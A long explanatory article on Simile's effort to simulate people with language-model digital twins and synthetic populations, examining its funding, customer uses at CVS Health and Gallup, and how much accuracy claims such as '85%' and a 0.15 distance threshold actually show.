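# Simulating eight billion people: Simile's ambition and what it would mean for persuasion and social science

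## How a language model can stand in for a person

Researchers and companies increasingly use AI systems in place of human respondents. They describe a person to the system, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as an estimate of what that person would have said. With enough descriptions, they can simulate a public and test questionnaires, products and experiments on it. Political scientists and computer scientists set out the basic method in 2022, and several companies now sell it. One of them, Simile, founded by Stanford University researchers, hopes eventually to simulate all eight billion people on Earth.

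### From predicting words to answering questions

The underlying system is a language model, an AI system trained to continue text. Given a description of a person, it can therefore answer as that person might. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the survey method, defines such a model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program draws one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is partly random, the same opening can lead to different continuations.

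People wrote the text that a language model is trained on, and the text is largely about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. Similarly, the next post in a web forum thread depends on who is writing it. So a model that learns to continue human text well also learns to continue it as many different sorts of people would.

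A description at the top of the text, like "come" and "eat" earlier, makes some answers more probable and others less. Argyle and colleagues wrote such descriptions for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. One described a young, upper-class, conservative white man who was a strong Republican, and ended with a request for four words that describe supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. For an old, poor, liberal white woman who was a strong Democrat, the four words for the same party were liberal, young, female and poor. The researchers then mixed lists like these with lists from survey participants and showed them to 2,873 people, who guessed that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The test was an easy one for GPT-3, because Americans have written a great deal about what each party thinks of the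 other.

### Profiles, twins and populations

A profile, which many papers call a persona, is a written description of a real or invented person for a language model to play. It can be one line long or fill many pages. An agent is a language model with a role, a memory and a setting in which it acts over several steps, so what it reads early on can change what it does later.

A digital twin is an agent built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief co-written by Simile's founders, describes one way to build one. An AI interviewer talks to a volunteer for two hours about their life and views. The full transcript goes into the prompt, the text that the model continues, along with an instruction to imitate that person. The model itself doesn't change, so it can imitate another volunteer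 when given a different transcript.

A synthetic population is a set of simulated people chosen to represent a real group. The choosing matters because the people who write on the web are not a fair sample of any country. Without any profile, models lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal respondents, as Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, note from earlier studies. Argyle and colleagues' remedy, which they named silicon sampling, is to take the profiles from a representative survey. In symbols, for a vote v and a type of person b,

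P(v) = Σ P(v | b) × P(b), summed over all types b.

The survey supplies P(b), the mix of people, and the model supplies only P(v | b), how each type votes. The method therefore corrects a skewed mix but not the model's mistakes about how a given type of person answers.

Researchers can combine twins into any group, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, but they cannot split a population of general profiles back into real individuals. A profile of a woman in her thirties, for example, represents millions of women rather than any particular one. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that their method did not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

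### Three claims that need separate evidence

When someone reports that simulated people are accurate, they may be making any of these claims:

- A digital twin answers as its own person does.
- A synthetic population gives the right shares of answers, so that if 60% of the real group says yes, 60% of the simulated group does too.
- Simulated people who interact produce what real groups produce, for instance the same rumours, friendships or price bubbles.

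An example with ten people shows how much the claim about individuals and the claim about shares can differ in accuracy. Suppose a village of ten residents votes on whether to build a swimming pool, and two suppliers each deliver ten twins.

| Resident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total yes | Residents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vote | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 6 | |
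| Supplier A's twins | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 | 2 |
| Supplier B's twins | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 | 6 |

Supplier A gets the total exactly right but eight of the ten residents wrong. Assigning six yeses and four noes at random would have matched about five residents (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Supplier B gets the total badly wrong but matches six residents, even though its twins contain no information about anyone. A hit rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial method.

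A council that only wants the total can safely use Supplier A. But suppose residents 1 to 5 are under forty and the rest are older. In the real vote, all five younger residents and one of the five older residents want the pool. Among Supplier A's twins, two of the younger and four of the older want it. The total is six in both cases, but anyone who breaks down the twins' votes by age will wrongly conclude that the pool is more popular with older residents.

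*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomly reassigning simulated answers across people leaves every total the same but removes all information about individuals. By contrast, if every digital twin's ratings are one point too high, the average is wrong but people are still ranked correctly, and a modest sample of real people is enough to correct the ratings. In the paper's reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies, twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average.

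A simulated population can match the real share of each answer on every question and still be made up of people who resemble nobody. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured how far real respondents lay from their nearest simulated neighbour. They focused on the worst-covered respondents and divided their distance by the same measure among real people, so a score of 1 means the simulated population does as well as a second human sample would. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. A crude method, which drew each answer separately from the real shares as if a person's religion had no bearing on their politics, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than all six models on both. The comparison favours the crude method because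 it used the real shares, and most of the models were small. Some larger models came close to the crude method or beat it, but no model in any setting beat a statistical method that also took account of how answers to pairs of questions go together.

When people interact, a small error in simulating one of them can change what the whole group does, and a questionnaire does not measure this effect. In an example that goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, ten people are on the edge of a riot. One will start alone, one will join if one other person has, one if two others have, and so on up to nine, so all ten end up rioting. If a simulation makes the second person wait for two others instead of one, the riot stops at one person, even though the other nine simulated people are accurate.

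Some evidence suggests that language models capture this sort of tie poorly. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models the profiles of real survey participants, including information about the people each participant discussed things with. That information helped predict which real participants believed false claims and which would pass them on, but it added little or nothing to the same predictions for simulated participants.

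### What people say and what they do

A twin that matched every survey answer would still only reproduce what a person says, which can differ greatly from what they do. Psychologists call the difference between stated intentions and conduct the intention–behaviour gap. Jetha, Bisserbe and colleagues (2020), in *Can Social Motivators Improve Handwashing Behavior among Children?*, sent observers into Philippine primary schools, where pupils who had received no special hygiene campaign washed their hands with soap after 2.5% of toilet visits. The rate that pupils reported in a survey was 73.7 percentage points higher, so twins that matched their survey answers perfectly would have put handwashing at about three visits in four.

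Exercise shows a milder gap between what people intend and what they do. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 46% of people who intend to be physically active fail to follow through. It also cites research in which over 75% of the variation in daily activity was between different days for the same person, and the rest was between people.

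That last figure is a problem for any fixed profile, which does not change between a person's good and bad days. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) prove, under two assumptions, that simulations built on fixed profiles cannot reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that depends on its particular circumstances, however detailed the profiles or large the model. Their result does not seem to rule out systems that rewrite the description of the person as the situation changes.

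Text from the web mostly records what people say rather than what they do. People choose what to put in a post or review, usually for others to read, and a pupil who walks past the soap without using it does not write about it. Joon Sung Park, Simile's chief executive, makes the same point in Latent Space's podcast interview *Simulation*, saying that web data consists mainly of attitudes, "with some behavior data that's sprinkled around here and there". He counts a decision as behaviour when it has real consequences, as when participants in an experiment receive what they bought in an online store.

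Park sells a remedy for this problem, but researchers elsewhere have also found signs of it. Choi and colleagues asked real and simulated people whether they believed false health claims and whether they would share them. The correlation between the two answers was 0.61 among real people and 0.93 among simulated ones. Real people sometimes share things they do not believe, to amuse their friends or show which side they are on. The study found that the models overstated how closely people's stated beliefs match their stated intentions, but it did not test how people behave.

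*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of them with a verified payment. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with the customer's own. The simulated messages closely matched the real ones for customers who ended up paying. Customers who never paid voiced resistance in 25.1% of their messages, but their simulated counterparts did so in only 13.5%. The simulated customers kept weighing the offer when the real ones made an excuse and stopped replying. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not solve the problem, because it then made the wrong customers lose interest.

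### Randomised trials and fine-tuning

Records of behaviour show what people did, but a company or a ministry usually wants to know what they would do if something changed. The standard way to find out is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. In the handwashing trial, Jetha and colleagues randomly chose half of 196 schools to run a six-week hygiene campaign, while the other half waited a year. If the schools had volunteered, the keenest might have signed up, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of their keenness from that of the campaign. Three months after the campaign ended, handwashing with soap was 3.7 percentage points more common in the schools that ran it. In the Latent Space interview, Park calls trials of this kind perhaps the most important data for modelling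 people, because everything stays equal except one thing.

One way to get such records into a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on a narrower set of data. Unlike a prompt, which changes only the text that the model continues, fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, and so the probabilities it assigns to every continuation. AI companies already fine-tune their models to be helpful assistants, and Chen suspects that this is why simulated customers are so reluctant to leave. Fine-tuning on human behaviour shifts the model away from acting like an assistant and towards acting like a person.

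Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, measured how much fine-tuning on real behaviour can improve a model's predictions. They used randomised trials in which the news site Upworthy had compared clicks on different headlines for the same article. They showed 2,892 pairs of these headlines to a small model and asked which one it would click. It picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After fine-tuning on the clicks from earlier tests, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model that had no such fine-tuning, reached 72.1%. In one pair, a question about why nobody calls Batman crazy lost by more than four to one to a plain statement about a superhero with a mental illness. Claude Opus 5.5 and the small model before fine-tuning had both picked the question. The small model generally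 favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks.

Fine-tuning had a smaller advantage for other behaviour. On news articles, it only matched a model that had the reader's history in its prompt, and no text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people watch a video. The Upworthy records show how many people saw each headline and how many clicked, but contain nothing about individual readers. A model fine-tuned on them can predict which headline an audience will prefer, but cannot stand in for any individual member of that audience.

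## What Simile says it will build, what it sells, and how commentators answered

Joon Sung Park told Latent Space in August 2026 that Simile trains one model of populations and another of individuals. Companies pay to test products, adverts and announcements on the simulated people. Park's larger aim is to simulate everyone on Earth, with the simulated people talking to and influencing one another. He wants to use this simulation to study problems such as bank runs, climate change and failing democracies.

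### From a simulated forum to eight billion people

Park founded Simile with Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, his former advisers at Stanford. Their research began with a problem in designing social networks. Designers can test a page on a few people, but they usually don't learn how millions of users will treat one another until after the launch. So in 2022 the group filled an imaginary web forum with thousands of simulated users. In 2023 it put 25 agents with memories and daily plans into a simulated town called Smallville. Park recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a June 2026 podcast interview, that social scientists then asked to run their experiments on the system. Company executives soon asked whether it could answer questions about their customers.

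Simile announced its first large funding round on 12 February 2026. Its founding post, *The Simulation Company*, pointed out that pilots and surgeons practise before anyone's life depends on them, whereas society's most important decisions reach the public without a rehearsal. Simile said it had built the first AI simulation of society and was developing a model to predict human behaviour "in any situation, at any scale". Later it hoped to simulate entire worlds, with "trillions of interacting decisions across individuals, organizations, cultures, and states". In an interview that day, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), Park said the long-term goal was to simulate eight billion people. Simile was then modelling hundreds of thousands, and he acknowledged that both the data and the computing efficiency were open questions.

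Liang set out the research plan in an undated essay, *Simulation: The Next Frontier for AI*. One of his examples is what would happen to a company's productivity and culture if it allowed remote work. The answer depends on many people reacting to one another over time. Liang lists what Simile must achieve before it can answer such questions:

- It needs accurate models of people and their surroundings. Today's language models miss much of human behaviour, so this will take new ways of collecting data.
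- It must run large simulations efficiently. Liang asks how to simulate eight billion people over a year, which comes to about 2.9 trillion decisions even if each person makes only one a day. He proposes models that work at several scales, from single people to whole populations.
- It must earn trust by giving calibrated probabilities, which means that events with a stated chance of 70% should happen about 70% of the time.

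Calibration is easy to check for frequent events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Democracies collapse too rarely, and in too many different ways, for anyone to check a simulator's forecasts of collapse this way.

Liang also expects simulators to answer questions that an ordinary forecast cannot, and he borrows a ranking of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some questions are about interventions, such as what would happen to a company's sales if everyone worked from home, and randomised trials can answer these. Others are counterfactual, meaning they concern a past that did not happen, such as whether last year's sales would have been higher if everyone had worked from home. A simulator could in principle run the year with and without that change and compare the sales.

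Liang also sees an advantage in having a complete record of how each simulated outcome came about. But the record only explains events inside the simulation. If simulated employees quit because they feel lonely at home, the company can read every step that led to their decision, but its real employees may still quit over pay.

In the June interview with Sequoia Capital, Park described his goal as a "CERN of human society", referring to the European particle physics laboratory. He wanted to know when bank runs happen, whether nations can cooperate on the climate, what signs precede the collapse of a democracy and how money originated. The answers all depend on how people respond to one another. A depositor who would otherwise leave money in the bank may withdraw it once others do, much like the ten people on the edge of a riot. Simulations were still quick to run, but Park imagined some that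 would take months and cost $100 million per run.

Looking five or ten years ahead, Park asked in August, "can we create a simulation of 8 billion people living on Earth?" He called this the vision rather than a forecast. He also reported an early glimpse of a scaling law, saying that Simile's models improve by predictable amounts with more data about people and more computing power, but he gave no figures. AI companies have used such laws to estimate how well a larger language model would perform before training it.

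Two months earlier he had told Sequoia Capital that general-purpose models had more or less stopped getting better at imitating people as they grew, because their makers train them to be rational. Both statements can be true if the gains come mainly from data about people. In that case, progress towards simulating eight billion people depends on how fast Simile can interview people and run experiments on them, and computing power alone will not be enough. Even with a scaling law for individual answers, we would not know how accurately simulated crowds behave.

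### Two funding rounds in six months

Index Ventures, a venture capital firm, led Simile's $100 million round in February. The other investors included Bain Capital Ventures and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Simile on the round. Simile announced a second round on 30 July 2026. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Greenoaks led it and that Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* puts the amount at more than $200 million. The valuation includes the new money, according to the AI newsletter Turing Post, so the investors in this round received roughly a tenth of the company.

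Index Ventures argues in *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) that AI has made it easy to build almost any product or campaign, so the scarce skill is now knowing which ones are worth building. Bain Capital Ventures adds that nearly every important decision rests on an assumption about what someone else will do, and that Simile offers a way to test that assumption before deciding. Both firms own part of Simile, so they have an interest in promoting it.

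### What customers buy

A customer usually starts by naming a group it wants to understand, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits members of that group, who consent to take part and receive an incentive. Its partners run survey panels that reach tens of millions of people worldwide. The founders' Stanford interviews lasted two hours, but Park is now considering which questions would reveal the most in 15 minutes. Simile is training an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person quickly.

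Simile builds digital twins from these data and loads them onto a website, where customers can filter and question them. The twins can answer a survey, react to an advert or click through a website that is still in development. The investment app Wealthfront was one of the first customers to ask for this kind of website testing. Because the interviews cover a person's life rather than one product, customers can reuse the same twins for later studies. Park argues that some traits, such as tolerance for risk, hardly change over the years. Other details, such as how often someone went to the pharmacy last week, do change.

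Park puts the current scale at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, which he considers more than enough for most commercial uses. Customers who want more twins mainly want to filter them into narrower groups. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group a customer wants to study, 100,000 twins include only about a hundred from that group.

Some customers also ask for a simulation in which the agents interact. For example, Simile simulates the individual financial analysts who question a listed company's executives about its results on regular earnings calls. It forecasts the analysts' questions and plays out how the conversation might go after different answers. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reports that Park told Bloomberg the model had correctly forecast eight out of ten analyst questions. The figure is hard to judge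 without knowing how many guesses the model had, because a list of fifty guesses would include eight of the ten questions far more easily than a list of ten. Analysts also return to the same subjects, such as profit margins and expected sales, so the listed company's own staff might have guessed nearly as many.

### CVS Health's simulated patients

The American pharmacy company CVS Health has published the most detailed account of Simile's product in use, a white paper titled *The Flight Simulator for Management*. Srikant Narasimhan, the executive who brought Simile into the company, wrote the paper, which divides simulation into four stages.

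| Stage | What the twins do | How to check the results | Use at CVS Health in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer questions at one point in time | Compare them with recent human surveys | In use |
| 2 | Go through an experience over days or weeks | Replay past changes and see whether known trends reappear | In use |
| 3 | Talk to and influence one another | Compare patterns, such as how often complaints escalate, with real transcripts | First trials |
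| 4 | Live in a simulated market or region | Ask whether the simulation would have predicted last year, and add fieldwork | Planned |

A simulation of all humanity would belong to stage 4, which CVS Health had not yet begun.

In one of the stage 1 studies, CVS Health wanted to know which pharmacy experiences matter most in getting patients to take their medicine as prescribed. It already knew that patients are more likely to do so if they have good experiences with the pharmacy. Its researchers used MaxDiff, a survey technique in which respondents see a few factors at a time and pick the most and least important. The simulated patients ranked trust in the pharmacy and confidence in its handling of medicines highest, above easy refills and pickup. Those who were not taking their medicine then gave reasons such as confusing instructions and worry about when to refill.

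The work took hours instead of weeks. For the launch of a pet pharmacy service, CVS Health developed and tested six concepts in three days instead of the two or three months it would have expected. The white paper contains no figures on whether real patients took their medicine more reliably afterwards. A simulated patient's explanation is also a statement about behaviour, and such statements can differ greatly from what people do, as they did for the Philippine pupils who reported washing their hands.

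CVS Health reports that its twins reproduced known findings with an agreement rate of 95% in the best case. The company feeds its old survey responses into the twins, and for one project it also gave them the results of about 50 earlier studies. Reproducing a finding proves little if the finding was already in the twins' data. Predicting results that nobody knew when Simile built the twins is a better test. CVS Health says that the twins predicted the direction and relative size of some new results, but it gives no numbers.

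Even the number of simulated people CVS Health uses is uncertain. In February 2026 the company was about to expand to 100,000, according to Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by 'the Sims' Wants to Revolutionize Public Opinion Research*. In March it had over 100,000, according to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026). But Dina wrote in July that the company had already used 400,000 the previous autumn.

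The larger figure may count people who took part in academic studies, rather than CVS customers with twins of their own. According to the white paper, the twins are grounded in 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in over 200 "behavioral scenarios". Turing Post gives almost the same numbers for SocSci210, a research dataset with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments.

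### Gallup's trial

The polling company Gallup also works with Simile but is more cautious. Gallup recruits its American panel by random selection so that the panel's answers can represent the whole population. Starting in autumn 2025, it interviewed about 1,000 panel members and used the interviews to create agents. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that the simulated answers of the general population came close enough to the real ones to justify further work, particularly on subjects the interviews had covered. Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion or to replace real people in surveys that track opinion over time.

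Gallup is still measuring how much accuracy falls when questions move away from the topics of the interviews, and how quickly the twins go out of date. It also wants to know how well they reproduce differences between demographic groups. These unknowns matter to Simile's customers, who buy twins largely to ask new questions about small groups. Simile's homepage nevertheless advertises a simulation platform based on the Gallup panel as "transparent, replicable, and empirically validated", and invites visitors to join the waiting list.

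### Total variation distance and the 0.15 threshold

To measure how well a simulated population matches a real one, Simile uses total variation distance. For each possible answer i, take the real share pᵢ and the simulated share qᵢ. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A distance of 0 means the two sets of shares are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all. The distance is also the fraction of simulated people who would have to change their answer to make the totals match. The formula halves the sum because each of these people makes one share too high and another too low.

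Park told Sequoia Capital that a distance below about 0.15 is "quite strong evidence for making decisions". Suppose that a referendum ends with 52% for yes and 48% for no, and that a simulation had forecast 45% and 55%. The distance is

½ × (|0.52 − 0.45| + |0.48 − 0.55|) = ½ × (0.07 + 0.07) = 0.07.

That is less than half of Park's limit, and the simulation has named the wrong winner.

With only two possible answers, each share can be wrong by almost 15 percentage points and still meet the limit. In this referendum, any forecast between 37% and 67% for yes would pass. A program that answers 50–50 to every question would score 0.02 without any information about the voters. A poll of just eight people, drawn at random from an evenly divided electorate, is off by about 0.14 on average. A distance below 0.15 guarantees the right winner only if the real winner has at least 65% of the vote.

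The limit is harder to meet when a question has more options. With five equally popular options, a random poll needs about thirty people to bring its average distance down to 0.15. Many questions companies ask have five or more options, and some have a clear favourite that a rough simulation would find.

But customers often want to compare several versions of a product, and then the errors need to be similar for each version. Suppose that 40% of real shoppers would buy a snack in blue packaging and 46% would buy it in green, while the simulation gives 48% for blue and 41% for green. The distances are 0.08 and 0.05, both well within the limit, but the company would wrongly choose blue. If the simulation had been eight points too high for both, the distance for green would have been larger, but the company would have correctly chosen green.

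Swyx, one of the Latent Space hosts, asked Park why anyone would pay for a simulation whose result they could guess. A politician with 50% approval knows that a scandal will hurt, and may not care whether approval falls to 20% or 40%. Park answered that people often misjudge the size of an effect even when its direction is obvious. But a limit of 0.15 is too loose to show whether approval would fall to 20% or 40%. A simulation that showed approval falling to 30% would pass whether the true figure was 16% or 44%.

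Park compares the field to the early days of statistics, before scientists had agreed on how much evidence a result needs, and does not present the threshold as final. CVS Health wants simulators to attach a confidence score to every result, and lets the required score depend on how much risk the company will accept. That is more sensible than a single threshold, because an error that hardly matters in a choice between a popular product and an unpopular one can reverse the predicted result of a close vote.

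### Whether simulations can match polls

Gizmodo described Simile as an attempt to replace opinion research with AI at a time when polls have a poor reputation. It mocked the finding that CVS Health's simulated pet owners did not consider giving their pets medicine a chore, calling it "Huge if true." Much of the published evidence is open to the same criticism, because when simulated people give an unsurprising answer, nobody can tell whether the interviews contributed anything to it.

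Predicting surprising answers is a harder test. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated respondents with real polls. One system came within 2.1 points of a poll on Donald Trump's approval, a question that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points, which would still fall within Park's limit for a yes-or-no question.

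Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error in a real poll, but it cannot correct a mistake that a simulation's model makes about everyone. A simulation of eight billion people could therefore be just as wrong as one of 5,000. Morris and colleagues tested approaches popular in the industry, but not Simile's interview-based twins. They published the work with Verasight, whose business is surveying real people.

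Aaru, a competitor of Simile, has a similarly mixed record. Huxiu's Chinese article *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) reports that Aaru took one day to repeat a complex survey by the accounting firm EY and closely matched its results. But Aaru got the 2024 US election wrong. Huxiu concludes that reproducing the past is different from predicting the future, and that the industry has no common standard for measuring either.

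A New Statesman article (2026) also expresses doubt that simulated polls can match human ones, but describes combining the two as more promising. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University told the magazine that a well-established method uses simulated respondents to get more out of a real survey, and called it "kind of like magic". In a simple version, a pollster questions 500 people who have simulated twins and finds that 52% of the people but 58% of their twins say yes. The twins' figure is six points too high. If 60% of another 10,000 twins say yes, the pollster subtracts six points and estimates 54%.

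This reduces the margin of error only if the twins' answers tend to match those of the people they simulate, so even a pollster who cares only about totals has a reason to want each twin to be accurate.

### The distance between the evidence and the goal

Turing Post calls Simile's strongest evidence "much narrower" than its goal. The newsletter considers simulated populations useful for weeding out weak ideas, repeating some studies of real people and choosing what to test live. Dina notes that the 85–99% accuracy figure comes from Simile itself and that the whole premise remains contested.

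Adding more twins of the current kind would not close this gap. Simile builds its twins from people who agree to take part. If its partners could reach 50 million people and all of them agreed, that would be about 0.6% of humanity. The company would have to infer how everyone else would behave from people who resemble them, and would need evidence that this works in countries and communities where few people have given an interview. It would also need evidence about how simulated people affect one another, since the questions about bank runs and democracies depend on those interactions.

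Park does not claim that Simile has this evidence. He told Latent Space that the industry was roughly where language models were at the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, already useful but with much progress ahead. Park trained as a painter, and he compares a simulation of society to a portrait, which is never exact but can bring out what matters most about its subject. But a painter knows which details matter and can safely leave out many others, while anyone simulating a bank run or a collapsing democracy has to find out which details matter as part of the work.

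### The temptation to stop asking people

In an opinion piece for HuffPost Greece, *Ποιον άνθρωπο προσομοιώνει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* ("Which human does AI simulate?"), Iakovos-Antonios Armaos (2026) suggests that bad simulations may be less dangerous than ones so convincing and cheap that we are tempted to believe we no longer need real people. Armaos was writing about MatrAIx, a research project with 8.3 billion invented profiles, but his argument applies equally to Simile.

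Simile's customers say they will not give in to this temptation. CVS Health (2026) writes that simulations "don't replace real-world research" and help the company choose what to test on real people. Park's answer is less clear. He told Latent Space that agents can now replace human panels where companies have historically used them, but then said that this does not really replace the panels, because the twins come from real people. He also said that the best way to introduce a new technology is often to replace something in an existing budget, and the existing market research budget pays for asking people.

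His best argument is that companies rarely ask people anything. They make many small decisions about their customers, and no customer would answer a thousand questions from one company. Even a mediocre answer from a twin may be better than a manager's guess. How accurate a simulation must be therefore depends on what it replaces. It can improve on a guess fairly easily, but if it replaces a survey, it needs to be nearly as good as the survey.

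Sonya Huang, who interviewed Park for Sequoia Capital, asked why a company shouldn't run a thousand Facebook adverts and count the clicks. Park replied that only certain kinds of people respond to online experiments, whereas Simile can represent a whole population. A simulation could also show further effects, such as whether a campaign for an electric car changes what buyers think of the maker's other cars. But clicks are real behaviour, and it is hard to see why a company would prefer a simulation when a live test is quick and cheap. Simulation has the most to offer where a live test would be slow, risky or unethical, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to check whether the simulation was right.

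Testing more ideas also increases the need for real people. Park told Huang that companies now test five to ten ideas at most, but could test a thousand ideas on a thousand groups at once. The more ideas a company tests, the more likely it is that the top idea scored highest because of an error. If a thousand ideas are equally good and their simulated scores are typically off by five points in either direction, the top-scoring idea will appear about 16 points better than it is. The company can discover this only by testing its favourites on real customers.

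Twins also go out of date, and Simile needs new interviews to update them. If companies questioned fewer people because twins were cheaper, Simile would have less material for new twins, and its customers would have fewer real answers to check the twins against.

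## Copies of 1,052 Americans: what "85% accurate" means

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which first appeared in November 2024, is the best-known evidence that a language model can imitate a particular person. Simile's founders began the study at Stanford before they started the company. They interviewed 1,052 Americans, built a digital twin of each one and compared the twins' answers with the people's own. According to the abstract, the twins replicated answers to a major social survey "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later". The twins gave the same answer as their person about 69% of the time, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 85% accuracy without mentioning the comparison with how consistently people repeat their own answers.

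Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since revised the study. In the November 2026 version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they rebuilt the twins with a newer model, added several comparisons and corrected some errors.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

In the summer of 2024 the survey firm Bovitz recruited participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person earned $60 for the interview and a first round of tests, and another $30 for a second round. The sample was somewhat more educated and more Democratic than the US population. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

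Each participant first talked to an AI interviewer called Isabella, which used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a study that interviews people across the United States about their lives. Because outsiders had written the script, the researchers could not tailor the questions to the tests that followed. Isabella first asked for the participant's life story, which could take about ten minutes, then asked about family, policing, politics, health, religion, work and money.

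The script had 99 questions, each with a time limit. After each reply, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, Isabella might ask about favourite trails, but would move on if someone answered a question about work with "I am a dentist". GPT-4o wrote short notes about the participant to keep track of the long conversation. On average, Isabella asked 82 follow-up questions and each participant spoke about 6,500 words.

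Participants then took the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances for decades. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Of the 1,458 people who had finished the first round, 1,052 completed the second.

The researchers then gave the model each transcript with up to four questions at a time and told it to answer "exactly as this person would". In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, Park compared the result to a good friend predicting what someone would say.

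The 2024 twins ran on GPT-4o, which needed extra steps. It first wrote notes on each transcript in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, then reasoned about every possible answer before choosing one. The 2026 twins run on Claude Opus 5.5, which does just as well without the notes.

### Where 85% and 86% come from

People do not always agree with themselves. Someone may report a great deal of confidence in banks one week and only some confidence two weeks later, although nothing has happened to the banks. The researchers therefore divided each twin's score by its person's own consistency:

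normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats

In the original analysis, which used 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, the twins matched about 69% of answers and people repeated about 81%:

0.69 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.85

Some of those matches were too easy, because the interview had asked nearly the same questions. For example, both the interview and the survey asked about marital status, and the survey asked for a star sign, which follows from the date of birth participants had given Isabella, the interviewer. The researchers later compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 from the survey. On the remaining 150, the GPT-4o twins matched 65.6% of participants' answers, while participants repeated 79.5% of their own. Normalised accuracy fell to 0.83.

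People also cite a figure of 86%, which comes from a revised version of the paper. In that version, Park and colleagues reported 83% for twins built from interviews, 82% for twins built from survey answers and 86% for twins built from both. The 86% is not an update of the 85%, because it comes from twins that had more information and were tested on fewer questions.

With Claude Opus 5.5, the interview twins score 0.88 and the combined twins 0.92. But papers still cite the original 85%, including *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026), which correctly describes it as a share of people's own consistency.

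### What normalised accuracy leaves out

Most of the 85% doesn't measure how well the twins capture individuals, because a twin can get a high normalised accuracy without any information about its person. On 132 of the questions, a program that gave everyone the most common answer in the sample would match 57.2% of answers. People repeated 78.8% of their own answers, so the program's normalised accuracy would be 0.73. A GPT-4o twin given only a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party scored 0.71.

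*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, more usefully compares the 85% with roughly 70% for twins given only demographic facts. It concludes that the interview adds about 15 points. On the 150 remaining questions, with Claude Opus 5.5, the interview adds nine points of raw accuracy, which means 13 or 14 more correct answers per person.

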